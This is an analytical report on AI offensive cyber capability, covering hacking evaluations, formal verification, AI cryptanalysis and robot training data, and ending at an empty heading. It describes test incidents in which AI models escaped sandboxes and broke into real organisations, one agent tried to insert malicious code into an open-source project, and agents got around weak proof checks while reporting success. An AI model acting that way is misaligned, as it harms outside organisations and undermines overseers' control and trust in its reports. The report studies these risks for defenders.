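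The biggest gap in AISI's test is the lack of defenders. The network had good technical security, but a model in Zero Energy could be as conspicuous as it liked and take as long as it needed, because nobody would cut off its access. Many real companies employ people to do that.

AISI also describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models could have done better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human partner. It didn't measure how much the models would help a skilled human attacker, who could supply the judgement they lack and leave the tedious work to them.

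The NCSC responded the same day in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, especially those that don't meet official security standards. It doesn't think the test proves that AI can reliably get into any hardened organisation, and it adds that defenders would probably be able to detect the attacks. This reading seems reasonable, although detection helps only if somebody acts on it in time.

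### Real products in the laboratory

Another weakness of simulated companies as evidence is that their builders may make mistakes that a commercial software maker wouldn't. Researchers can avoid this by letting a model look for unknown flaws in real products, in a laboratory where it can't hurt anyone.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, does this with a set of challenges called FrontierCyber. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rates of OpenAI's two models were:

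| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | none | none |

GPT-6 Astra did at least twice as well as the older model at every level except the top one, elite, where neither model solved any challenges. The difficulty labels can't be very exact, since GPT-6 Astra solved more of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. The elite result gives some support to people who think the best-protected products will keep resisting attack, but the support would be stronger if the other scores had risen slowly.

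These results cover GPT-6 Astra, not its successor, which was much quicker in Zero Energy. They also concern one product at a time. A company with secure products can still lose its data if someone configures them badly, and a flaw in one product may not help an attacker if the company has other defences.

### Tests that reached real companies

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers discovered that their models had broken into real organisations during tests. Nobody had intended this.

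OpenAI was the first to disclose a break-in by its own models. On 21 July it said that several of them had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. This case stands out because the models got past a defence that OpenAI had set up to contain them.

Anthropic then checked its own records and found that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. It published the findings on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model that Anthropic didn't plan to release.

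The models' instructions described the test environment as a sealed simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Forkast identifies Anthropic's testing partner as Irregular, the company behind FrontierCyber. As in Zero Energy, the models had no cyber safeguards. Anthropic confirmed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had switched them off for the tests.

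In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January. The company's first search, which relied on an AI agent to pick out the relevant records, had missed some of them. Anthropic says staff came across those records while preparing material for the AI evaluator METR. *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) traces all four incidents to the same misconfiguration.

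The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. This isn't a success rate, because many of the runs may never have had internet access, and most of the models had no reason to attack a real company when their assigned targets were simulated. Nobody knows how often the models would have got in if told to try.

At first, Anthropic mainly blamed the test equipment. In September, after a closer review, it also judged the models' behaviour to be misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real. That behaviour is a reason for closer human supervision of such agents. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

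AI models from Google and Meta have also hacked other companies. CNN reported Meta's case in August 2026, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express reported Google's in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*.

Unlike the systems in a cyber range, the ones in these cases belonged to real organisations, which had not set up their defences for a test. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that the models mostly got in by basic means, such as using exposed login details. Nobody had chosen the organisations for being hard to attack. So the incidents are good evidence that AI can get into carelessly defended systems, but weak evidence about well-defended ones.

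On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual transfers of data leaving its research systems during a routine test. AISI disclosed in its *Incident Report* that some of the agents, which it had deliberately given internet access, had been acting against real people and organisations.

AISI reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 actions that went beyond what it had allowed. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The models involved included Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*.

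This is one of the few cases in which people on duty caught AI agents in the act, and they did so because of the data the agents were sending out. However, the team was watching its own systems and knew that a hacking test was under way there. An ordinary company has to pick out an intruder among thousands of employees who send files and log in from new places.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

The accidental break-ins don't show what AI agents can do when someone directs them at a well-resourced company, but a case from October comes closer. Cathedral, a security start-up, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through another company's software. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026), from the security news site eSecurity Planet, reports both sides' accounts.

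Cathedral said its agents had reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. It said the agents had not reached its source code, customers' conversations with Claude, or its models' weights, the parameters a thief would need to run a copy.

They also disagreed about whether Cathedral had behaved properly. Anthropic's bug bounty programme rewards outsiders who report flaws and sets rules for how they may look for them. Anthropic said that Cathedral had broken those rules and overstated the risk. Cathedral said it had followed the standards of security research.

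Both accounts of the intrusion could be largely true, because a company can lose sensitive data such as salary records and messages without losing its most valuable secrets. If Anthropic's account is right, the company had kept its most important systems apart from its business software, whereas the Equifax attackers got from one website into dozens of unrelated databases. But that doesn't prove Anthropic's most important systems would have withstood a longer attack, or one by agents whose owners didn't intend to stop and report what they found.

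The intrusion is good evidence that AI agents can get into part of a company that takes security seriously. It is less clear how much the AI contributed. Human testers were breaking into the systems of companies that hired them long before modern AI, and if Cathedral's researchers chose the entry point themselves, they may have done the hardest part. The case also shows that a company can be exposed through its suppliers, however well it protects its own programs.

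### Attacks by criminals and governments

Criminals and governments have also begun to use AI agents. In its annual review for 2026, the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency more than it changes their goals, according to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026).

In June, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand said AI would transform hacking and defence within months. Martin reported that, by late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

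On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. He expected AI to let attackers find and exploit old weaknesses on a far larger scale, including ones organisations had put up with for years, rather than to bring new kinds of attack. Martin noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had still not seen attacks increase in line with the number of flaws that software makers were finding. The NCSC also warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, in *Cyber chief* (2026).

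Three weeks later the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had shown "a marked rise" since September. The two statements could both be true. Organisations can take weeks to notice and report a break-in, and attacks could have risen markedly without keeping pace with the enormous number of newly discovered flaws.

The attackers used software that security professionals had written for testing their clients. They combined it with cheap open models, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that one such tool was apparently behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. The FBI had warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using the tool.

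The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people working by hand, and they learned from failures immediately. Within minutes, they could find a forgotten password or an unprotected service that might once have gone unnoticed for years. But they exploited no new weaknesses and gave attackers no new abilities. The NCSC thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

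The agents also left many signs of their activity for defenders to notice. That may change if someone builds tools designed for stealth.

On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using AI had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (2026). The danger the NCSC had expected within two years had therefore begun to appear within weeks. However, attackers may target a power company without getting into it, or get into its office computers without being able to turn off the electricity.

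### Why real attacks look less advanced

In Zero Energy, AI models did original research to get through expert-designed defences, while in the real world, criminals used AI agents to collect passwords that people had forgotten to delete. This difference has at least three possible explanations, which lead to different forecasts.

Criminals may not have models as good as Astra yet. The cheap open models they download are some months behind, and OpenAI tries to stop its customers from using Astra for crime. If this is the main reason original attacks haven't appeared, they should begin to in 2027, once open models catch up.

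Another possibility is that criminals don't need more advanced attacks, because simple ones still work against enough careless organisations. In that case, attacks will become more advanced only when those organisations improve their defences.

Some advanced attacks may also have already happened without anyone recognising them. The NCSC knows mainly about incidents that organisations notice and report, and a quiet attack through an unknown flaw is less likely to be among them. This can't explain the large number of simple attacks, but it means official reports may understate what the best attackers are doing.

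The difference in models probably explains a good deal, because even GPT-5.6 Sol, which was better than many models that criminals can get, failed every time it attempted Zero Energy. The supply of easy targets also matters, because even a criminal with the best model would save money by starting with the companies that are easiest to rob.

### A test against active defenders

None of this evidence shows whether AI can beat a well-run defence with people on duty. In such a contest, the attacker has to reach the goal before the defenders notice and shut it out:

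time the attacker needs < time to detect the attacker + time to remove it

Zero Energy measured only how long an attack takes, not how long defenders take to find and remove the intruder. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours in a typical run and 5.3 in its fastest. Equifax took 76 days to notice its intruders, long enough to complete a 15-hour operation more than a hundred times. A security team that found and removed every intruder within two hours would have stopped all twelve of Astra's runs.

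Faster models would give defenders less time. If the model's reading and writing took up 80 percent of a 15.4-hour run, running the model eight times as fast would shorten the run to about 4.6 hours. A model might gain more from stealth than from speed, since even a slow attack can succeed if nobody notices it. Stealth can also slow an attack, because an intruder who wants to look like an ordinary employee can't try thousands of things a minute.

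AISI has announced that the next version of Zero Energy will test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside it. This will show whether the models can break into the network as well as move around inside it, but it will answer the larger question only if real defenders take part.

A convincing test would use close copies of the networks of several organisations that independent experts consider well run, including cloud systems, current patches and simulated staff. The organisations' own security teams would defend the copies on their normal shifts, with their usual tools and powers and no warning of when an attack would come. The copies would have to be properly sealed off, given what happened in the summer. Teams of human experts would attack the same networks under the same time limits for comparison, because good human attackers often succeed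 too.

A test of AI hacking would need to cover more than one organisation, because with only one network nobody could tell whether the result came from the attacker's skill or from the particular target. CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency, recently carried out two simulated attacks and got very different results, as Geller (2026) reports in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*.

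There would also have to be many attempts, because even if defenders stopped 20 attacks out of 20, the agents could still have a success rate of up to about 14 percent. A much lower rate could be enough for a patient attacker. If each attempt had a 5 percent chance of success, 50 independent attempts would have a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and would cost about $8,400 at Astra's median price.

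In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, because a team that catches one intruder looks harder for the next and repairs whatever let it in. The agents would learn too. The researchers should therefore have the agents attack the same defenders repeatedly over several weeks and record whether the success rate rises or falls. Defenders should also be free to use AI, although NCSC official David Chismon thinks that automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on and that AI will help attackers more in the short term.

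If the defenders removed the agents nearly every time, and kept doing so as new models came out, the sceptics would be right that a well-run organisation can keep AI out. That would reassure the few organisations that can pay for such a team, but it would do little for a school or a small hospital. If the agents reached their goals about as often with defenders on duty as without them, organisations would have to depend on software with fewer flaws.

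## Can a computer system be made that AI cannot break?

Engineers can already build small programs that attackers cannot break through coding mistakes, provided a few assumptions hold. They use formal verification, which means writing a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. No company runs entirely on such programs, and attackers can target the assumptions instead.

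### How to prove something about a program

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do or must never do. A short program might, for example, add up a list of *n* numbers. Programmers count positions from 0, so the last number is at position *n* − 1.

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + list[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The specification requires that 0 ≤ *i* < *n* whenever the program reads position *i*, so the program never reads past the end of the list. This matters because somebody's password might be stored just after the list. In 2014 a mistake of this kind, known as Heartbleed, let outsiders read private data from the memory of many web servers.

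The proof is short. The program sets *i* to 0 and only increases it, so *i* is never negative. It reads position *i* only after checking that *i* is less than *n*, and it doesn't change *i* between the check and the read. Adding 1 to *i* could make it negative only if *i* were already the largest whole number the computer can store. That can't happen, because *i* is less than *n* before the addition, so the result is at most *n*, which the computer can already store.

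If the programmer had typed ≤ instead of <, the program would also read position *n*, one past the end. Ordinary tests might miss this, because the extra number could happen to be 0. A checker, which is a program that tests each step of a proof against the rules of logic, would reject the proof, since *i* ≤ *n* doesn't imply *i* < *n*.

A proof covers every possible input, so it can rule out attacks that its authors never thought of. Suppose engineers prove that a program always outputs the correct sum. An attacker who could trick it into running other code could make it output something else, which would contradict the proof. So if the proof's assumptions are true, no such trick exists for any attacker to find, however intelligent.

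### Why Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will behave in a particular way. Alfonseca and others later used this to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent AI. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre on existential risk, explains why the theorem doesn't stop people from proving things about particular programs.

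The theorem depends on awkward cases, such as a program that runs a second program and does something unsafe if the second one finishes. A method that could always determine whether the unsafe step happens could also determine whether any given program finishes, and mathematicians have proved that no method can do that.

But engineers can choose which program to write. If they can't prove that a program is safe, they rewrite it more simply and try again. They will sometimes throw out a program that was safe, which wastes effort but doesn't let an attacker in.

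### seL4

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the computer's memory and decides which programs may communicate. A microkernel does as little else as possible, so there is less code to prove correct.

seL4 had 8,700 lines of code in the language C and 600 in assembly language, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The researchers verified 7,500 of the lines of C. Their proof ran to 200,000 lines, about 27 for each line of verified code, and would make a stack of paper half a metre high. Designing, writing and verifying the kernel took about 25 person-years, though this included a lot of new research and new tools. CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates C into instructions for a processor), took about three person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked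 Proofs* (2026).

The main proof, finished in 2009, shows that seL4's C code does exactly what its specification describes. The researchers later proved that a program running on seL4 can't change another program's data without permission and, in a suitable set-up, can't read that data either. This holds even for unverified programs, because the proof covers what the kernel allows them to do. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes another proof, for two types of processor, that covers the translation from C into the code the processor runs.

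These proofs still assume that the hardware works as described. The original proofs also left out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines of code that start the system.

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of use, nobody has found the verified code departing from its specification. Engineers did find small defects in the start-up code and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The project is judging its own work, but if the proofs are sound, one would expect flaws to appear just outside the verified part, as these did. The CompCert compiler has a similar record with outside testers, who spent about six years of processor time trying to make it produce wrong code and failed, though they succeeded with every other compiler they tested.

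### The helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid professional hackers to attack vehicles as part of its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. In 2013 they attacked Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that the hackers gained enough control to crash it or send it wherever they liked. Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack it, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

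The HACMS researchers first practised on a small quadcopter, rewriting about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code. They then helped Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in formal methods, rebuild the helicopter's software. The computer that communicates with the ground now ran seL4, which divided it into two partitions. Fisher explains in *Formal Methods at Scale* that one held the security-critical code, while the other ran the camera software on ordinary Linux. The researchers also proved that the system would withstand badly formed messages and messages from unauthorised senders.

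DARPA gave the hackers six weeks to break into the new version, and they failed. It then gave them control of the camera partition, as if they had already broken into the weakest part of the system. They also had all the code and documentation but still couldn't get out of that partition. In February 2017 the hackers attacked again while the helicopter was flying with people on board. They damaged some subsystems but could not affect the safety of the flight.

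The helicopter test is good evidence that software with a proof behind it can contain an intruder. In AISI's Zero Energy test, a foothold was enough for AI models to take over the research network, but the helicopter's hackers had a much better foothold and got no further. Still, DARPA overstates the result when it writes that the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay in their partition. Klein and colleagues write that much of the vehicles' software had no proof behind it, and that they had no overall proof of the system's security. The hackers were also people with limited time, so the test doesn't show how long the design would hold against thousands of AI agents.

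A helicopter is also unusually easy to specify, because it should obey only authorised commands from the ground. It would be much harder to write down everything a hospital's computers should and shouldn't allow.

### What a proof leaves out

A specification can omit something important. A program that reads nothing and always reports a total of 0 meets the specification above, because it never reads past the end of the list. A bank could correctly prove that its software never creates or destroys money, and the software could still let anyone move money out of anyone else's account.

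Hardware can behave differently from its description. In January 2018 researchers announced Spectre, a family of flaws in most modern processors. To save time, a processor guesses what a program will do next and starts doing it early. In the list program, it might read position *i* before it has finished checking that *i* is less than *n*. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the result, but the early read can change how quickly it fetches other data later. Another program can sometimes work out secrets from the timing. The proof is still valid mathematics, but the official description of the processor didn't include this behaviour. Klein and colleagues say that seL4's proof of confidentiality doesn't cover leaks through timing, so engineers have to prevent those by other means.

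Owners can also configure a verified program badly. If they give two programs permission to write to each other's memory, seL4 will correctly allow it. Even the quadcopter's computer had tens of thousands of objects and permissions to set up. Klein and colleagues therefore built a tool that generates the settings from a simple diagram of the system, along with proofs that the settings match the diagram.

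Most systems run unverified software alongside the verified part. An intruder who can't leave the camera partition can still spoil the pictures and send false data to the rest of the helicopter, so the other software has to check whatever it receives. On a company's server, the unverified partition might hold the customer database a thief wants.

Finally, an AI can deceive the people who use a system. An employee who thinks the voice on the phone is the chief executive may transfer a million dollars even if every program works as specified. Companies can limit the damage by requiring two people to approve large payments, but a persuasive AI might deceive both.

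More verification would help secure a system's configuration and the software that runs alongside the proved code, and processor makers could describe their products more completely. But verification can't do much to prevent staff from being deceived. So a very capable AI facing a well-verified system would probably target the hardware or the staff rather than the proved code.

### Encryption

The security of encryption depends on the difficulty of a mathematical problem as well as on correct code. An attacker can break a cipher by trying every key or by finding a shortcut. Trying every key is hopeless against AES, which Hotz gave as an example of a problem that stays hard however fast the thinker is. Intelligence helps an attacker find a shortcut only if one exists.

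Mathematicians have proved that one cipher, the one-time pad, is unbreakable. The sender shifts each letter of the message by a random amount that only the sender and recipient know, and never uses those shifts again. Someone who intercepts the five letters QXKZB can't tell whether the message was HELLO, LATER or any other five letters, because each would need a different set of shifts and all the sets are equally likely. But the key has to be as long as everything the two people will ever send each other, so hardly anyone uses this method.

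Ordinary ciphers have short keys and no proof that they can't be broken. People trust them because experts have tried to break them for years and failed, but a better mathematician, human or AI, might succeed.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), thinks AI endangers public-key encryption more than symmetric ciphers such as AES. With a symmetric cipher, the sender and the recipient share a key. The designers of these ciphers scramble the data in a deliberately messy way, and Green doubts that extra intelligence alone will untangle it. Public-key encryption lets two strangers communicate without first sharing a secret. It needs a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse without a secret key. People have found only a handful of suitable calculations, and Green thinks too few people have studied them for anyone to be certain that no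 good attacks remain undiscovered.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported two results, which cost about $100,000 each. In one, Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. For the smallest key size, the attack cut the work needed from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. Mythos found it in about 60 hours, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. According to Green, the attack used no new mathematics and only applied known tools more thoroughly.

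The other result matters less, though it sounds more alarming. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and Mythos made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages per second. At first, the model made no serious attempt at the problem, treating an improvement as impossible, so the researcher had to keep encouraging it.

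On 30 November Anthropic published four papers about lattices, the mathematical structures behind the new encryption standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These "post-quantum" standards are designed to resist quantum computers, which could break much of today's public-key encryption if anyone builds a large enough one. One paper describes a better way to attack the new standards with a quantum computer, but Martin (2026) notes in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three papers support the security of lattice-based encryption.

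A separate discovery does affect ciphers in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that three days earlier the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told the operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum encryption.

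| Target of the AI-assisted attack | Result | In use? |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Keys about half as strong as experts thought | No, only a candidate |
| AES-128 with 7 of its 10 rounds | Faster attack, still impossible in practice | Only with all 10 rounds |
| LEA with 13 of its 24 rounds | Key found in under an hour on a desktop computer | Only with all 24 rounds |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Better attack in theory, for quantum computers | Yes, organisations are adopting them |
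| Undisclosed | Weakness of unknown severity | Yes |

The companies haven't named the affected ciphers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that they also haven't said whether the discovery breaks these ciphers or only weakens the assumptions behind them. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed, advised people to assume that it concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the most common public-key methods (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The official advice fits this, since the post-quantum standards replace public-key methods but not AES.

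Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems off the old ciphers in the first half of 2027, and the most critical systems earlier. They had expected the move to take several years. Judging by the new schedule, they seem to take the weakness seriously but don't think criminals are about to break the ciphers. Delay is already risky, because spies can record encrypted messages today and read them once they can break the cipher.

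Hotz's example, AES, has therefore held up so far. The safety of public-key encryption looks less certain than it did a year ago. Defenders can switch to another cipher, but switching is slow, and that delay limits them.

### Does AI make proofs cheap?

Attackers usually bypass encryption without solving the mathematics behind it. Anthropic says Mythos found programming mistakes in several major encryption libraries, the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data. Mathematical proofs can rule out this kind of mistake, and AI has become good at writing such proofs.

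*VeruSAGE*, by Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, tested whether AI agents could prove that code met its specification, using 849 tasks from eight verified systems written in Rust. The best combination of model and agent succeeded on more than 80 percent of the tasks and took an average of 7.2 minutes per task. It did as well on 157 tasks from a system first put online in November 2025, so it probably hadn't memorised the answers. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old.

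The remaining tasks may be the hardest, and one unproved part can leave the whole system vulnerable. The experiment also started with finished specifications. Notes on a talk about this research, *PAgE 2026 Keynote*, stress that people wrote the specifications and the agents supplied only the proofs. If an agent writes both and nobody checks the specification, the agent may prove something useless.

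Larger projects have also gone well. *APAS-VERUS* (Milnes, 2026) describes how Milnes used AI to write and verify all 121 versions of the algorithms in a textbook, including 81 that do several things at once. Microsoft is rewriting its main encryption library in Rust and verifying it as it goes. A presentation by the Lean project (2026), which develops the proof language Lean, quotes Son Ho of Microsoft: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

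The clearest figures on cost come from a project in which AI agents wrote and verified security software, including encryption code and a chat program. People spent 20 to 40 times less on supervision than comparable verification by hand would have required. The agents proved full correctness only for selected encryption routines. For the rest, they proved that the code was free of errors such as reading past the end of a list. The proofs missed some defects, which people found by running tests and reading the specifications. When the checks were weak, the agents tried to get around them and reported success.

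If the same saving applied to seL4, its 25 person-years would shrink to between 7 and 15 months. This is a rough guide, because that figure included years of research that nobody has to repeat.

Most companies haven't benefited yet. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a thesis finished in May, says that verified code still costs so much to write that companies rarely use it in their products. This doesn't contradict Ho, whose colleagues are experts working on a library that a huge number of people depend on. AI has made proofs cheap, but not yet the rest of the job, which includes deciding what to prove and writing the code in a form that allows it.

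### The mass of old code

The Linux kernel alone has about 40 million lines of code, more than 5,000 times as many as the researchers verified in seL4. At 27 lines of proof per line of code, a proof of the kernel would be more than a billion lines long. At seL4's rate, it would take about 130,000 person-years, or at least 3,000 if AI cut the labour fortyfold. Linux programmers would keep changing the code in the meantime, and they didn't write it with proofs in mind.

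Engineers will therefore verify a few critical parts and use them to contain the rest, as they did in the helicopter. That works when the valuable part is small, such as the code that controls a brake or stores encryption keys. It is less useful for a company whose secrets are spread across its email, its spreadsheets and software from dozens of suppliers.

Verification may help more with new code. In the earlier example of a product that gained 20 new flaws a year, repairs alone could not get the number of flaws much below 20. If proofs prevented 18 of the 20, thorough repairs would leave about two.

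### The race between attack and patch

Until someone replaces the old code, its owners depend on patches. Verizon's 2024 data breach report looked at critical flaws that criminals were known to be using. Mass attacks typically began about 5 days after a flaw became public, but organisations took about 55 days to patch half of the affected systems. Both figures predate today's AI agents, and attackers are probably faster now.

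A simple model shows what each side could gain from more speed. Suppose that owners patch half of the remaining systems every *h* days, and that attacks begin after *a* days. The average system is then open to attack for:

exposed days = (*h* / ln 2) × 2^(−*a*/*h*)

| Days to patch half the systems | Days until attacks begin | Average exposed days |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 5 | 75 |
| 55 | 0 | 79 |
| 27.5 | 5 | 35 |
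| 27.5 | 0 | 40 |

If AI lets criminals attack immediately, exposure rises by only about 6 percent, because most systems were still unpatched when the attacks began. If AI also helps owners patch twice as fast, exposure falls by nearly half compared with the first row. So defenders could gain much more than attackers from extra speed in dealing with known flaws.

However, the model covers only flaws that already have a patch, and it doesn't account for the number of attackers. AI can enable far more people to attack in those 75 days. It can also find flaws that the software's makers don't know about, and Anthropic says that people are struggling to confirm and fix all the flaws that AI models report. A web browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital may have to wait for the maker of a scanner to approve a patch, and the maker may have gone out of business.

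AI can write and test a patch quickly, but it can't make a hospital switch off its scanner on a busy day to install it. Large software companies, which control their own updates, will probably gain more from AI than attackers do. Organisations with old equipment and few technical staff will probably lose, at least for some years.

### What would settle it

The makers of a widely used program could set aside one version, add no features to it, and fix the flaws that each new AI model finds. If better models soon found almost no flaws, that would support the sceptics' view that a program contains a limited number of them. If every new model found hundreds more, attackers would keep their advantage until somebody rewrote the program.

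Governments could publish monthly figures on how long attackers take to exploit a flaw and how long defenders take to patch it, separately for large companies, hospitals and schools. They would also need to count intrusions that used a flaw with no patch, because faster patching can't prevent those.

DARPA could repeat the helicopter test with the best current AI agents. They should get the code, control of the camera partition and several months to look for weaknesses in both the processor and the software. A second team of agents could attack the same helicopter running ordinary software, to show how much protection the verified kernel adds. If the second team took over the helicopter within hours and the first was still confined to the camera partition after months, engineers would have a strong reason to rebuild the software in power stations and medical devices the same way. An escape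 would also be useful, because it would show which assumptions had failed.

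## Can robots learn physical skill from internet data?

An AI system that got into a warehouse's computers could pack a box only if the warehouse had a robot with that skill. Robots can now learn a good deal from video of people, including internet video. The most reliable robots have also learned from recordings of real robots doing the job, but an hour of these recordings is now sometimes enough.

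### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train a large model. The largest set of robot recordings he had seen reported lasted about one year (*Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, editorial, *Science Robotics*, August 2025).

It is easy to reconstruct the sum for text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, at roughly three quarters of a word each. For someone who reads 240 words a minute and never sleeps:

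15 trillion tokens × 0.75 ≈ 11 trillion words

11 trillion words ÷ 240 words per minute ≈ 47 billion minutes ≈ 90,000 years

This is close enough to Goldberg's figure. In The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he says he counted only text. The editorial counts images too, but the estimate is too rough for the difference to matter.

Goldberg's figure of one year for robot data is less solid because it covers only teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot by remote control while a computer records every movement. His company, Ambi Robotics, had collected 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort parcels. Counting that data, the gap is about 4,500 to one instead of 100,000 to one, though parcel-sorting data would teach a robot little about other tasks, such as making a bed.

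Other companies have also recorded far more than a year of robot data. Scale AI, which sells training data, collected over 100,000 hours of robot recordings, or about 11 years' worth, in a single year, according to Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*.

Goldberg points out that eight hours of teleoperation yields only eight hours of data. But many people can do it at once. Suppose a company ran 10,000 robots for 16 hours a day:

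10,000 robots × 16 hours × 365 days = 58.4 million hours ≈ 6,700 years of data per year

The company would reach 100,000 years of data in 15 years, and ten such companies would do it in 18 months. If the operators earned $20 an hour, their wages would total about $17.5 billion, which is less than several technology companies each spend on data centres in a year. So a rich enough buyer could close the gap, given time.

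The buyer would also have to pay for varied recordings, and this sum doesn't include that cost. If all 10,000 robots folded the same towel, the second thousand years of recordings would add almost nothing to the first.

### What a video leaves out

Goldberg notes that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, folding laundry and handling objects, but a robot can't simply copy what it sees.

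One problem is that video is flat, and a robot needs to know where each finger was in three dimensions to repeat a movement. Software can only estimate those positions. Small errors don't matter much when a robot waves, but an error of less than a millimetre can make it drop a glass of water. Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to solve this problem in the foreseeable future.

A video also lacks the commands that drive a robot's motors. A person's arm and a robot's arm have different joints and lengths, so the robot must move its joints differently to produce the same hand movement. A camera does not record the force and touch that a person relies on to open a jar.

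Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba and several factory robots, thinks the missing sense of touch is the most serious of these gaps. His September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* describes an experiment by the Swedish scientist Roland Johansson. A woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After Johansson's team numbed her fingertips, she fumbled, failed to pick up a match that had fallen on the table, and took about four times as long.

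The skin on the inside of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object beginning to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before it falls.

Brooks also argues that AI succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers already knew how to capture the right information. Telephone companies had spent decades working out which parts of a sound people need in order to understand it, and writing had preserved language for thousands of years. Nobody has a comparable way to record, transmit and replay touch. Brooks therefore thinks that companies such as Figure and Tesla, which planned to train humanoid robots mainly on video, were collecting the wrong data.

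Teleoperation leaves out much of the same information. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who observes that operators cannot sense the forces on the robot's wrists well, can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them, and feel nothing it touches. Holson guesses that the robots are accurate to within one to three centimetres. That is accurate enough to fold a towel, which is probably why so many demonstrations involve towels.

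The woman in the match experiment did eventually light the match, which weakens the experiment as evidence against learning from video. She could see the match and still feel forces in the rest of her hand, and she had a lifetime of practice. So touch makes a person much faster and surer, but sight can replace some of it. A robot can also grip an object without knowing the right force in advance, for example by using soft fingers or squeezing until the object stops slipping.

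### An hour of reading and an hour of handling

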